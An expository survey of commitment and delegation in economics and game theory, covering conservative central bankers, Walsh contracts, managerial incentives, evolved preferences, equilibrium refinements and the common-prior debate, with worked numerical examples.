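|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's preferences (b = 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 10 |
| A conservative banker (b = 0.3) | 0.6 | 1.06 | −1.54 | 6.9 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation (b = 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| A binding rule that allows for the shock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 6 |

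The best value of b here is about 0.3. Rogoff proved that the ideal banker always gives inflation more weight than society does, but never infinitely more. At b = 1 the response to shocks is exactly right, so lowering b slightly does almost no harm to that response, while average inflation starts to fall at once. When b is close to zero, lowering it further reduces the loss from average inflation very little, but makes the response to shocks noticeably worse. If the shocks were twice as large, society's loss would be 20 with a banker who ignored output, compared with 16 with a banker who shared its preferences.

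Rogoff expected legislators to complain about such a banker. Once people have agreed on their wages, Congress sincerely wants more inflation than he will allow. It will reappoint him anyway, because people will expect less inflation next time if they know he will be in charge.

For delegation to work, the public also has to know what the central banker is like. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be sure of a banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that a rough idea is probably enough, and that people can get one from a candidate's career, past statements and friends.

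### Walsh's contract

Ten years later, Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) showed how to avoid the trade-off, at least in theory. In the inflation model, a bank with discretion ignores the effect of its policy on expectations, a loss of 2λk for each unit of inflation, or 4 with the numbers used here. The government can use the banker's pay to make the banker take this loss into account.

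Suppose the banker shares society's preferences but loses 4 for every unit of inflation. He then minimises π² + (y − 2)² + 4π, which gives π = −u/2. Inflation averages zero, and he responds to each shock as the binding rule requires, so society's loss is 6. The penalty also averages zero, because he loses 4 after a bad shock and gains 4 after a good one, when prices fall.

Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* obtained the same result without payments. The government gives the bank a target equal to the best inflation rate minus the expected bias, here 0 − 2 = −2. The bank's usual bias then raises inflation 2 above the target, so inflation averages zero. This arrangement does better than Rogoff's banker, although the bank misses its target by 2 on average.

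For the contract to depend only on inflation, the banker must otherwise weigh inflation and output as society does. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, warned that a banker who cares only about inflation would still respond badly to shocks. He also warned against letting bankers choose their own objectives. By Rogoff's reasoning, a conservative banker would gain by handing policy to someone even more conservative, who would want to do the same. The process ends with a banker who gives unemployment no weight.

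Walsh thought that New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 matched the contract approach well. Under the Act, the finance minister and the bank's governor publicly agreed on a target, initially inflation of 0 to 2 percent, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters and livestock disease. The governor was free to choose how to pursue the target but could be dismissed for missing it. In simple cases, the threat of dismissal can have the same effect as Walsh's penalty. A government can credibly threaten to fire a banker who inflates, even if it privately welcomes the inflation, as long as it can find a replacement.

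Candel-Sánchez and Campoy-Miñarro (2004), in *Is the Walsh Contract Really Optimal?*, argued that a government would choose a different penalty from the one in Walsh's contract if paying the central bank cost the government something. Chortareas and Miller (2007), in *The Walsh contract for central bankers proves optimal after all!*, replied that the earlier paper had left out the need to pay the banker enough to take the job.

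Changes to the model of the economy matter more. If wage-setters know something about the shock before they sign wage contracts, the temptation to inflate varies, and a fixed penalty cannot always offset it. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, showed that a conservative banker is then worth having even when contracts and targets are available. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, added a floor of zero on interest rates. When rates are at the floor, a central bank would like people to expect more inflation. The best contract in their model sometimes taxes inflation and sometimes subsidises it.

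### McCallum's objection

Walsh's contract removes the banker's temptation to inflate, but the government that wrote the contract is still tempted. In the model without shocks, cancelling the penalty once people expect zero inflation would halve society's loss, just as breaking a believed promise does. The banker would agree to the cancellation, and people who foresaw this would not expect zero inflation. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) concluded that contracts "merely relocate" the inconsistency.

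His other "fallacy" was the belief that a central bank that cannot commit itself must inflate. He argued that nothing prevents such a bank from keeping average inflation low while still responding to recessions. A bank that did so would resemble McClennen's resolute chooser.

Rogoff had already considered the argument that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government, and he took it seriously. He replied that legislatures are slow. Surprise inflation works only until people renegotiate their wages, so the bank's independence needs to last only that long. But he saw that the slowness itself needs explaining, because if every legislator wanted to overrule the bank, nobody would use their procedural rights to cause a delay. For there to be a delay, somebody has to lose from the surprise, as creditors do. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, described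 political institutions that can make rewriting the bank's mandate slow, unrewarding or impossible, and gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation.

In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Jensen (1997) let the government change the contract after signing it. Suppose that changing the penalty by d adds d²/4 to the government's loss. In the model without shocks, the government then announces a penalty of 4.8 per unit of inflation and cuts it to 3.2 after people have set their wages. Inflation is 0.4, much lower than the 2 that would occur with no penalty, but it reaches zero only if the loss from changing the contract is infinite.

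Jensen also found that the cost makes it harder to sustain zero inflation through reputation. Without delegation, the government keeps a promise of zero inflation if it gives the next period at least half the weight of this one. If it has instead promised to leave the correct penalty of 4 in place, breaking its word reduces its loss by 0.67 this period and increases it by only 0.8 in the next, because people who have lost their trust expect inflation of just 0.4. It therefore has to give the next period a weight of at least 0.83. Jensen's delegation reduces both the temptation to break the promise and the punishment for doing so, and the milder punishment has the larger effect.

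John Driffill and Zeno Rotondi found a way around this in a comment on Jensen's article. *Appendix to 'Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation'* explains that the government can announce a harsher penalty than it needs and then enforce the one that produces zero inflation. In the example, it could announce 4.8 and enforce 4. The government would gain only 0.24 by cutting the penalty further and would lose 0.64 in the next period, so a weight of 0.375 is now enough, less than it would need without delegation. However, the public has to accept an announcement that it knows the government will not fully carry out, which seems to be a weakness in a device meant to build trust.

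Others looked for cases in which delegation helps even if a contract is no harder to undo than a policy. In *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008), a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project and is tempted not to pay afterwards. It can write either the payment or the appointment of an official into law, and both are equally costly to reverse. If the government knows the project's value in advance, McCallum is right and the official adds nothing. If it doesn't, a payment written into law can't vary with the project's value, whereas the official can pay less when the project turns out to be worth less. The government is then willing to invest more in commitment, because it no longer has to overpay for poor projects. Perino assumes, though, that the official is not tempted to withhold payment as the government is.

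These replies show that delegation can help, but in most of them it works only if something makes the appointment harder to reverse than the policy. Whether countries with independent central banks have had lower inflation is a separate question.

### Managers who care about sales

Firms can delegate for the same reason. John Vickers (1985), Steven Sklivas (1987), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) separately studied owners who pay their managers for sales as well as profit.

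In the duopoly where the price is 14 minus total output and each unit costs 4, suppose owner 1 tells his manager to maximise 3/8 of profit plus 5/8 of sales revenue. The manager then behaves as if each unit cost 1.5. If the rival can see the contract and maximises profit, firm 1 produces 5 and the rival produces 2.5. These are the outputs they would choose if firm 1 moved first, so owner 1 earns the Stackelberg payoff of 12.5 even though both firms choose their outputs at the same time.

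The other owner can do the same. In the equilibrium between owners, each gives profit and revenue equal weight, so both managers behave as if the unit cost were 2.

| Who rewards sales | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 3.33 | 3.33 | 7.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Owner 1 only | 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Both owners | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

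Both owners would be better off if neither could delegate. But if one owner went back to rewarding profit alone while his rival's manager still behaved as if the cost were 2, that owner would earn 7.1 instead of 8. Delegation lowers the price, so customers gain.

The incentive reverses if firms choose prices. Suppose the goods are similar but not identical, and each firm's sales equal 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With a unit cost of 4, profit-maximising firms each charge 6 and earn 8. Each owner now wants a manager who is reluctant to sell, because the rival will respond to a higher price by raising its own. In equilibrium both owners penalise sales slightly, so that their managers act as if each unit cost about 4.27. The firms then each charge 6.18 and earn 8.33, at their customers' expense.

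In both cases, an owner distorts his manager's incentives in whichever direction makes the rival's response more favourable. This makes the theory hard to apply, because an outsider who cannot tell whether firms are competing in quantities or in prices cannot say whether they should reward or penalise sales.

### Contracts that rivals cannot see

A rival rarely sees a manager's contract, and even a published contract may have a private amendment. Michael Katz examined this problem in 1991. If the contract is secret, owner 1 is like a leader who can still change his output. Once firm 2 had settled on 2.5, owner 1 would pay his manager to produce less than 5. Firm 2 therefore doesn't expect firm 1 to produce 5, and both firms return to 3.33.

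Katz showed more generally that if a principal can give an agent any incentives at no cost, and rivals cannot see them, delegation adds no new Nash equilibrium outcomes. Delegation can still matter if the agent differs from the principal in a way that no contract can cheaply remove, such as a greater dislike of risk. This favours Rogoff's approach over Walsh's when people cannot observe the terms of the central banker's contract, because a government can secretly change what a banker earns but would find it harder to change what he cares about.

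### Emotions and evolved preferences

A person's own preferences are even harder to renegotiate. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as anger and guilt can act as commitments. He imagined a thief considering whether to steal a man's $200 briefcase. Pressing charges would cost the man $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who thinks he is coolly rational expects him not to do it. If the thief knows that the man would be angry enough to press charges anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone. Similarly, guilt can make a person a trustworthy business partner even when nobody could catch her cheating.

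This works only if others can recognise the emotion and are hard to fool with an imitation. Frank pointed to blushing, tone of voice and facial expressions, which people control poorly. In an experiment, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that strangers who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cooperate with them. Frank expected detection to be imperfect, and both honest people and cheats to survive. If almost everyone were honest, few people would bother to check, and cheats would do well.

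Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalized the idea in 1992 with the indirect evolutionary approach. People act on their preferences, and the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences spread, without anyone choosing them for their strategic effect.

Evolution leads to the same poor result as the two owners' choices if random pairs from a large population play the duopoly and everyone can see how much their opponent likes sales. In a population of profit maximisers, who earn 11.1, a newcomer who behaves as if the unit cost were 1.5 earns 12.5, so her preferences spread. The population settles where everyone behaves as if the cost were 2 and earns 8.

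If opponents can't see a player's preferences, liking sales only lowers her profit. In a population where everyone produces 4, a profit maximiser produces 3 and earns 9. Her preferences spread until everyone produces 3.33.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised the comparison in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They allowed every possible preference over a game's outcomes and asked which outcomes could resist small groups of newcomers. When opponents cannot see preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so strategic preferences have no lasting effect on it. When opponents can see preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the symmetric games they studied, this means that no strategy would give everyone a higher payoff if everyone played it.

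This differs from the example, where visible preferences lead everyone to earn 8, because the example allows people to vary only in how much they like sales. Suppose some newcomers are indifferent between all outputs. They are willing to produce 4 against the existing population, earning the usual 8, and 2.5 against each other, earning 12.5. They do better on average, so they spread. The prediction therefore depends on which preferences can arise as well as on who can see them.

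Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also let people see an opponent's preferences only some of the time. Their conclusions about outcomes without randomization mostly still hold if people almost always or almost never see them. The exception is an inefficient equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by changing strategy. It is stable when preferences are completely hidden, but even a very small chance of seeing them can make it unstable.

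## 1986–1994: One planner or a separate agent at each move

A manager who likes sales is useful to an owner because their goals differ. By contrast, Selten's 1975 paper on perfectness treats each player as a team of agents who all have that player's payoffs, with one agent for each information set. Each agent makes one decision and takes the others' decisions as given. Theorists call the resulting game the agent form. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) credit Strotz with the idea of an equilibrium among such agents, though Strotz's later selves, unlike Selten's agents, disagree about what they want.

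Splitting a player in this way can cause problems, because even a team with a single goal can fail to coordinate. Suppose a woman can take a payoff of 1 today or wait. If she waits, she can take a payoff of 2 tomorrow or throw it away.

| | Tomorrow's agent takes 2 | Tomorrow's agent throws it away |
|---|---|---|
| Today's agent takes 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Today's agent waits | 2 | 0 |

A single planner, who can change both choices at once, waits and takes 2. The agent form has a second equilibrium, in which today's agent takes 1 for the team and tomorrow's agent plans to throw the 2 away. Today's agent would get 0 by waiting, and tomorrow's agent cannot change the outcome because she never gets to move.

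Subgame perfection solves the problem in this case. Tomorrow's decision is a subgame in which taking 2 is better than throwing it away, so tomorrow's agent takes it and today's agent waits. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) give the general argument in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. Suppose a player could gain by changing her strategy in some subgame, and consider the smallest such subgame. Her choices in the subgames inside it are already optimal, and her first choice is optimal given those, so she cannot gain by changing her strategy after all.

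Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium also covers games with no smaller subgame to examine, such as the one in which the incumbent could not see the size of the entrant's shop. Suppose each agent intends to take one action but has a tiny chance of taking any of the others by mistake. Play can then reach every information set, so every agent's choice matters. A set of strategies passes Selten's test if there is some pattern of mistakes, shrinking towards zero, against which every agent's intended action stays optimal. Suppose, for example, that today's agent waits by mistake 1 time in 1,000. Throwing away the 2 then costs the team 0.002 on average, so tomorrow's agent will not plan to do it. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one such equilibrium. He considered the normal form an inadequate basis for the test and proposed the agent form instead. (Under perfect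 recall, Kuhn's theorem guarantees that a player loses nothing by having her agents randomize separately.)

### Two trees with one table

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, took the opposite view. They asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backward induction, repeated deletion of dominated strategies, and invariance. Invariance means the solution depends only on the reduced normal form, the table of strategies and payoffs that remains after removing any strategy that duplicates another or a random mixture of others.

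They did not deny that games unfold over time. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain the position, a player deciding everything in advance could think through each consideration that would arise during play, and each would affect her incentives in the same way. *The normal form is not sufficient* (2001), which disputes the principle, reports that Roger Myerson attributed this defence to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

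Thompson had supplied the mathematics in the early 1950s. His *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* gives four simple changes that can turn any tree into any equivalent one:

- merging two successive moves by the same player, if she learns nothing in between
- swapping the order of two moves, if the second player does not see the first move
- adding or deleting a move that has no effect
- removing or restoring a player's knowledge of her own earlier move

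The last change can turn a player with perfect recall into one who forgets. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that it alters a game's strategic features. They proved that the other three changes, one of them modified, are enough to reduce any finite tree with perfect recall to its reduced normal form.

Even merging two moves is controversial, as an example from Hillas and Kohlberg shows. Player 1 can stop, choose A, or choose B. Player 2 learns whether she stopped, but not whether she chose A or B, and then goes left or right. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

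| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1 chooses A | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose player 1 first decides whether to stop, and only then chooses between A and B. If she continues, she enters a subgame in which A is better for her whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore expects A and goes right, so player 1 continues and earns 4.

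If she instead chooses among all three actions in one move, another equilibrium, in which she stops and player 2 plans to go left, also passes Selten's test. If she unexpectedly continues, he concludes that her hand slipped, and he may think that it slipped towards B more often than towards A.

On Selten's view, these are different games. In the first tree, player 1 can reconsider after deciding to continue, and even if she continued by mistake, she would then deliberately choose A. On Kohlberg and Mertens's view, she faces the same problem in both trees, so a theory that gives different answers for the two trees is defective.

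### What an unexpected move means

The two views also differ on how a player should interpret a surprise. Suppose Maria can stay at home, which gives her and Tom a payoff of 2 each, or go out. If she goes out, Tom learns this, and each of them must choose between a concert and a football match without contacting the other.

| | Tom goes to the concert | Tom goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Maria stays at home | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
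| Maria goes to the concert | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Maria goes to the match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once Maria is out, both players going to the match is an equilibrium. If she expects this, she stays at home, and the result is subgame perfect.

But Tom can reason that Maria gave up 2 by going out, and that the match would give her at most 1. Only the concert could make going out worthwhile for her, so he should go to the concert. Maria can foresee this, so she goes out and gets 3. Theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A player who uses it interprets an unexpected move as part of a sensible plan whenever possible.

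Forward induction does not require a game tree. In the table, going to the match is worse for Maria than staying at home whatever Tom does, so we can delete it. Tom then never does worse by choosing the concert over the match, so we can delete the match for him as well. Maria is left choosing between a payoff of 3 at the concert and 2 at home.

If separate agents decide for Maria and the first sends her out by mistake, Tom learns nothing about where the second will send her. MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) draws the same distinction in lecture slides. Backward induction makes sense if unexpected moves are mistakes, and forward induction makes sense if they are deliberate attempts to influence others. According to the slides, economists use refinements based on backward induction everywhere in dynamic games, while refinements based on forward induction are used less often but are important in models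 of signalling and bargaining.

*Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993) reports an experiment with a game of this kind, in which one player could take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. The option changed how people played, but the experimenters found only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect arose because only one player had the option, which made her preferred outcome stand out. Tom might go to the concert because Maria is the one with the option, without working out what she gave up.

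Deleting strategies in rounds is also a problem because the result can depend on the order of deletion. In another of Hillas and Kohlberg's examples, player 1 has one action that is best whatever player 2 does. It gives her 2 if he goes left and 1 if he goes right, and he gets 0 either way. She also has two bad actions. Player 2 does better going left against the first and right against the second. If the theorist deletes the second bad action first, the next round deletes "right" and player 1 gets 2. Starting with the first bad action instead leads to deleting "left", and player 1 gets 1. No single equilibrium can survive both orders of deletion, so Kohlberg and Mertens took sets of equilibria as their solutions.

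### Mistakes by one's own later agents

Selten's agents allow for one another's mistakes, including mistakes by agents of the same player. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, use two small game trees to show how this affects a player's current choice. To illustrate the first, suppose a woman has a form that is worth 1 each to her and her husband if it reaches an office. She can keep it and deliver it herself, or hand it to him to deliver.

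Handing the form to her husband passes Selten's test, because she should do so if her own later agent would forget it 2 times in 1,000 and he would forget it only once. But as a complete plan, keeping and delivering the form always earns her 1, while handing it over earns her 1 or 0, depending on what he does. A plan can therefore pass Selten's test even if it never does better than another plan and sometimes does worse.

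In 1984 van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which a player allows for other people's mistakes but not for her own later ones. Under this definition, the woman keeps the form. In the second tree, her husband is not involved, and she can deliver the form now or put it off. Van Damme's definition permits her to put it off, because she trusts herself to deliver it later. Blume and Meier find this odd, since by waiting she risks a mistake and gains nothing. They propose a third definition, in which she allows for her own later mistakes but treats them as infinitely less likely than anybody else's.

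| Definition | Keep the form or hand it over? | Deliver it now or later? |
|---|---|---|
| Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium | Either | Now |
| Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium | Keep it | Either |
| Blume and Meier's combination | Keep it | Now |

In some games, no solution satisfies both Selten's definition and van Damme's. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which two people agree on what a decision should be and vote on which of them will make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for himself, they toss a coin. Under van Damme's definition, each person trusts himself not to make a mistake, so he votes for himself to avoid the other's mistakes. Under Selten's, at least one person is at least as likely to make a mistake as the other, and that person votes for the other.

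These disagreements depend on exact ties. If sending the form with her husband were worth 0.99 instead of 1, she would keep it under all three definitions. Blume and Meier cite proofs that in any tree, for all but exceptional payoffs, Selten's equilibria, van Damme's and the sequential equilibria of Kreps and Wilson are the same. In the game with A and B, however, the two trees still have different answers after small changes to the payoffs.

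### Finding the subgame in the table

One way to remove that difference is to restrict the mistakes. In 1978 Myerson proposed proper equilibrium, which requires that if one mistake loses a player more than another, he makes it far less often. If player 2 plans to go left, player 1 loses 1 by choosing A instead of stopping, and 2 by choosing B, so he must choose B far less often than A. If player 2 has to move, he should therefore expect that player 1 chose A, and go right. This means the equilibrium in which player 1 stops is not proper.

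Myerson's definition of proper equilibrium uses only the normal form, the table of strategies and payoffs. Van Damme's main result in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984) is that a proper equilibrium of a normal form is quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form. Hillas and Kohlberg once conjectured the converse, that strategies quasi-perfect in every such tree must be proper, but later found a counterexample. The converse holds if the strategies must be quasi-perfect in every tree under the same sequence of mistakes.

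In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (1993), Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson looked for information sets and subgames in the table itself, using a property they called strategic independence. In the game with A and B, player 2's choice makes no difference if player 1 stops. He can therefore choose as if he knew that she had continued, even if he has to write his choice down before she moves. The four cells in which she continues form a subgame of the table, whichever tree the table came from. The only equilibrium in those cells is A and right, so player 1 should continue in both trees.

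In general, a player can treat a subset of her opponents' strategies as if it were news she had received, provided that she can combine any two of the strategies she is considering into a third. The third must have the same consequences as the first if the opponents' choices lie in the subset, and the same consequences as the second if they do not. The fruit grower can use her forecasts to combine "always pick" and "always wait" into a plan to pick after a warning and wait after an all-clear.

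A single tree cannot always display every such set. *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (1994), by the same three economists, gives an exact condition under which one can, and a procedure for constructing the tree.

### What depends on how one reads the game

Empty threats are still not credible when a game is analyzed from its payoff table. In the entry game, planning to fight never earns the incumbent more than planning to share, and it earns less if the entrant comes in. Deleting dominated strategies therefore removes the threat even when both firms must choose at once, where subgame perfection does not rule it out. Selten's trembling-hand test rejects the threat too. A commitment the entrant can see does make the threat work, but it also changes the table because the entrant can respond to it. Both sides agree that deciding early is not enough to make a threat credible.

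The two views still differ on whether a player's later choices are made by the same person or by separate agents. If the same person plans today and moves tomorrow, others can treat her first move as a clue to her second, and she has little reason to guard against her own later choices. If a separate agent who may make mistakes moves tomorrow, the first move may not be a clue to the second, and the player may have reason to guard against those mistakes. Theorems about game trees can't establish which description fits a given player, and choosing between them is harder when the player forgets her own moves.

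For people who think only a few steps ahead, the tree may matter for a simpler reason. In cognitive-hierarchy models, the least sophisticated players choose at random and the others respond to players less sophisticated than themselves. A random player who chooses among "stop", A and B in a single move stops a third of the time. If she first chooses whether to stop, and only then chooses between A and B, she stops half the time, and anyone trying to predict her should take this into account. Experimenters often ask subjects to submit a complete strategy instead of playing move by move. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, concludes that in these models the request can change what the subjects are predicted to do.

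## 1995–2000: The dispute over the common prior

Judging a plan ex ante requires a prior, whether the player is one planner or a team of agents. In games with private information, theorists usually assume a common prior, a single probability distribution that every player updates on their private information to form their beliefs. The distribution behind Harsanyi's chance move is an example. By the 1990s, three well-known results relied on the common prior, and some game theorists had begun to doubt that it meant anything.

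### Agreement, trade and equilibrium

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, describe two firms that each take a soil sample from a tract that may hold oil. To add numbers, suppose the chance of oil is 55 percent before sampling. A good sample raises it to 70 percent, and a bad one lowers it to 40 percent. Both results are equally likely, and the samples are independent given whether there is oil. Each firm sees only its own sample. Firm 1's is good and firm 2's is bad.

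If the firms told each other their probabilities, each could work out the other's sample, and both would put the chance at 56 percent. Aumann (1976) proved a general result of this kind in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities are equal.

To prove this, let P be everything that the two people commonly know. Person 1's probability for the event, q₁, is part of P, so given P, she would assign the event that probability whatever her private information was. Averaging over her possible private information therefore gives q₁ as the probability of the event given P alone. The same argument for person 2 gives q₂. Both averages use the same prior and the same P, so q₁ = q₂.

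Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, chance picks 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. One person learns whether the number is above 2, and the other learns whether it is 4. The event is that the number is 1 or 4. If the number is 1, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the second person cannot rule out 3, and if the number were 3, the first person would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

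In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to markets. They assumed that traders do not like risk, share a prior, and made every worthwhile exchange before any private information arrived. New private information then gives them no reason to trade. If it were common knowledge that a trade benefited everyone, they would have gained by agreeing to it in advance, so they would not have made every worthwhile exchange. For example, firm 1 might offer 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is oil. Firm 2 would sell if it considered only its own sample. But firm 2 can infer from the offer that firm 1's sample was good, so it values the ticket at 0.56 and refuses.

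The third result concerns correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives private advice drawn from a known joint distribution and nobody gains by ignoring it. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) illustrates it with a game that could describe two drivers at a narrow bridge.

| | Driver 2 gives way | Driver 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
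| Driver 1 drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the advice is equally likely to be that both give way, that only driver 1 does, or that only driver 2 does. A driver advised to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or drive on, so she expects 2.5 from either action. A driver advised to drive on knows the other will give way, so she gets 5 by driving on and would get 4 by giving way. Each driver averages 3.33, compared with 2.5 in the equilibrium where they randomize independently.

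In 1987 Aumann proved that if players share a prior over everything relevant, including what each of them will do, and each always maximises expected utility given what she knows, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium distribution, even without an actual adviser. Without the common prior, the remaining assumptions imply much less. For example, two drivers could each be certain that the other will give way, so both drive on and collide every time.

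### Do rational people share a prior?

The main defence of the common prior is that differences in belief should come only from differences in information. Aumann attributed this view to Harsanyi, who saw no rational basis for people who have always had the same information to assign different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

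Stephen Morris examined the arguments for the common prior assumption in 1995 and, by Hédoin's account, found most of them pragmatic. One is that economists could explain anything if they could choose a different prior for each person. Ziv Hellman quotes a version of this argument in which differing priors can generate "virtually any outcome". But economists routinely let people's tastes differ, which gives them just as much freedom. Leonard Savage's standard theory of subjective probability derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her own choices, and it does not require people to agree on either.

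Differing priors can also yield definite predictions. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, used them to explain a puzzle about the pricing of newly listed shares. Suppose an asset pays 1 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads on its second toss. Some traders initially consider every bias equally likely, and others give more weight to extreme biases. All of them value the asset at 0.5. After a first toss of heads, the first group values it at 2/3 and the second at 3/4. After tails, the values are 1/3 and 1/4. Whoever owns the asset can expect to sell it after the first toss to whichever group is then more optimistic, for 3/4 after heads or 1/3 after tails. If nobody can sell an asset they don't own, it should trade at about 0.54 before the first toss, which is more than the 0.5 anyone would pay to keep it. The premium disappears as the traders see more tosses and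 their beliefs converge.

Shared evidence may lead people to agree about a coin, but it helps less with their beliefs about one another. Hédoin points out that the right belief about a social event depends on what other people believe. A driver with a "rational" way to choose a prior should use it to predict the other driver only if she thinks he uses it too.

### A prior without an earlier stage

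The firms had a time before sampling when they could have held the same beliefs. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) objected that many situations have no such stage. He considered two readings of Aumann's model. If the earlier stage took place, the priors were real beliefs, but nothing guarantees that they were identical or commonly known. The players must also have assigned probabilities to their own later actions, which is hard to interpret. Gul called this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian". If the stage never took place, the players have only their present beliefs, and Gul regarded their priors as "artifacts of a notational device".

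The device he meant is the model's set of possible states, which serves only to represent the players' infinite hierarchies of beliefs about the facts and about one another's beliefs. Mertens and Zamir's *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* formally modeled these hierarchies in 1985. If the levels of a player's hierarchy are consistent with one another, and this is common knowledge, the hierarchy also determines her beliefs about the other players' hierarchies. Each hierarchy can therefore serve as one of Harsanyi's types.

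This construction specifies every possible type and what each would believe about the others, but not p(t), the probability that a player has type t, which appears in the sum that makes ex ante and interim judgements agree. A player does not need p(t) to decide what to do, because her best action depends only on her current beliefs. A theorist can choose any positive values for p(t) and obtain a prior that fits one player, but the difficulty is finding a single prior that fits every player.

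Sometimes no common prior exists. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, reproduce an example of Gul's in which a woman knows whether it is raining but her brother does not. He puts the chance of rain at either 40 or 50 percent, and she thinks these two estimates are equally likely whether or not it is raining. All this is common knowledge, except for what she knows about the weather and which estimate he holds. A common prior that fits her beliefs must make his estimate independent of the weather. Both estimates would then have to equal the prior chance of rain, which is impossible because they differ.

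### Aumann's reply

Aumann answered Gul in the same year with a theorem about taking information away from players. His model includes the players' actual information and every situation in which one or more of them would know less. His two axioms are that players with the same information have the same probabilities, and that a player who learns something updates by Bayes' rule while the others' beliefs stay the same.

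These axioms imply a common prior. If neither firm had a sample, both would have the same information and therefore, by the first axiom, the same probabilities. Those probabilities are the common prior, and each firm reaches its present beliefs by updating them on its own sample.

Aumann treated the stage at which players have no information as hypothetical. He wrote that arguments in axiomatic theories "depend crucially on hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". If there had been a real earlier stage at which the players' beliefs already differed, he would attribute the difference to even earlier information and place the hypothetical stage before that. He saw "no evidence or even argument" that people could commonly know that their priors differed.

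He was right that a theory may use imaginary situations, as Savage's does when it derives a person's probabilities from choices between bets that nobody will ever offer her. But he already assumes in his first axiom that only information can make beliefs differ, which is what the critics doubted. Hédoin therefore considers the defence tautological, and cites sports betting as everyday evidence that people with the same information disagree. The thought experiment also becomes unclear when the information is a lifetime's experience, because it is much harder to say what a person would believe if she had never learned anything than to imagine a firm without its soil sample.

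Even if the defence succeeded, its users would also need to show that rational people know what their common prior is. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the defence only gives a reason to think they update on the same prior.

Hanson (2006) gave a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. Suppose a woman is more optimistic than her brother only because she inherited a gene that he could just as easily have inherited. If she accepts that the inheritance had nothing to do with the facts, she has no good reason to trust her optimism over his caution. Hanson concluded that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors, though those who disagree about the origins can have different ones.

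### A test that needs no past

Dov Samet in 1998 and Yossi Feinberg in 2000 showed what a common prior means for people who have only their present beliefs. With finitely many possible states, beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which each person would expect to gain under any private information that person might have. A bet is a set of payments that add up to zero in every state.

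Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 0.7 and 0.4, and both probabilities are common knowledge. The second sells the first a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the event happens. The buyer expects to gain 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15, and the seller expects to gain 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to bet, so both still want to bet, and no common prior fits their beliefs. The two firms also held probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, but if firm 1's sample had been bad, it would have expected to lose 0.15 by buying at 0.55. The firms therefore did not both always expect to gain from this bet.

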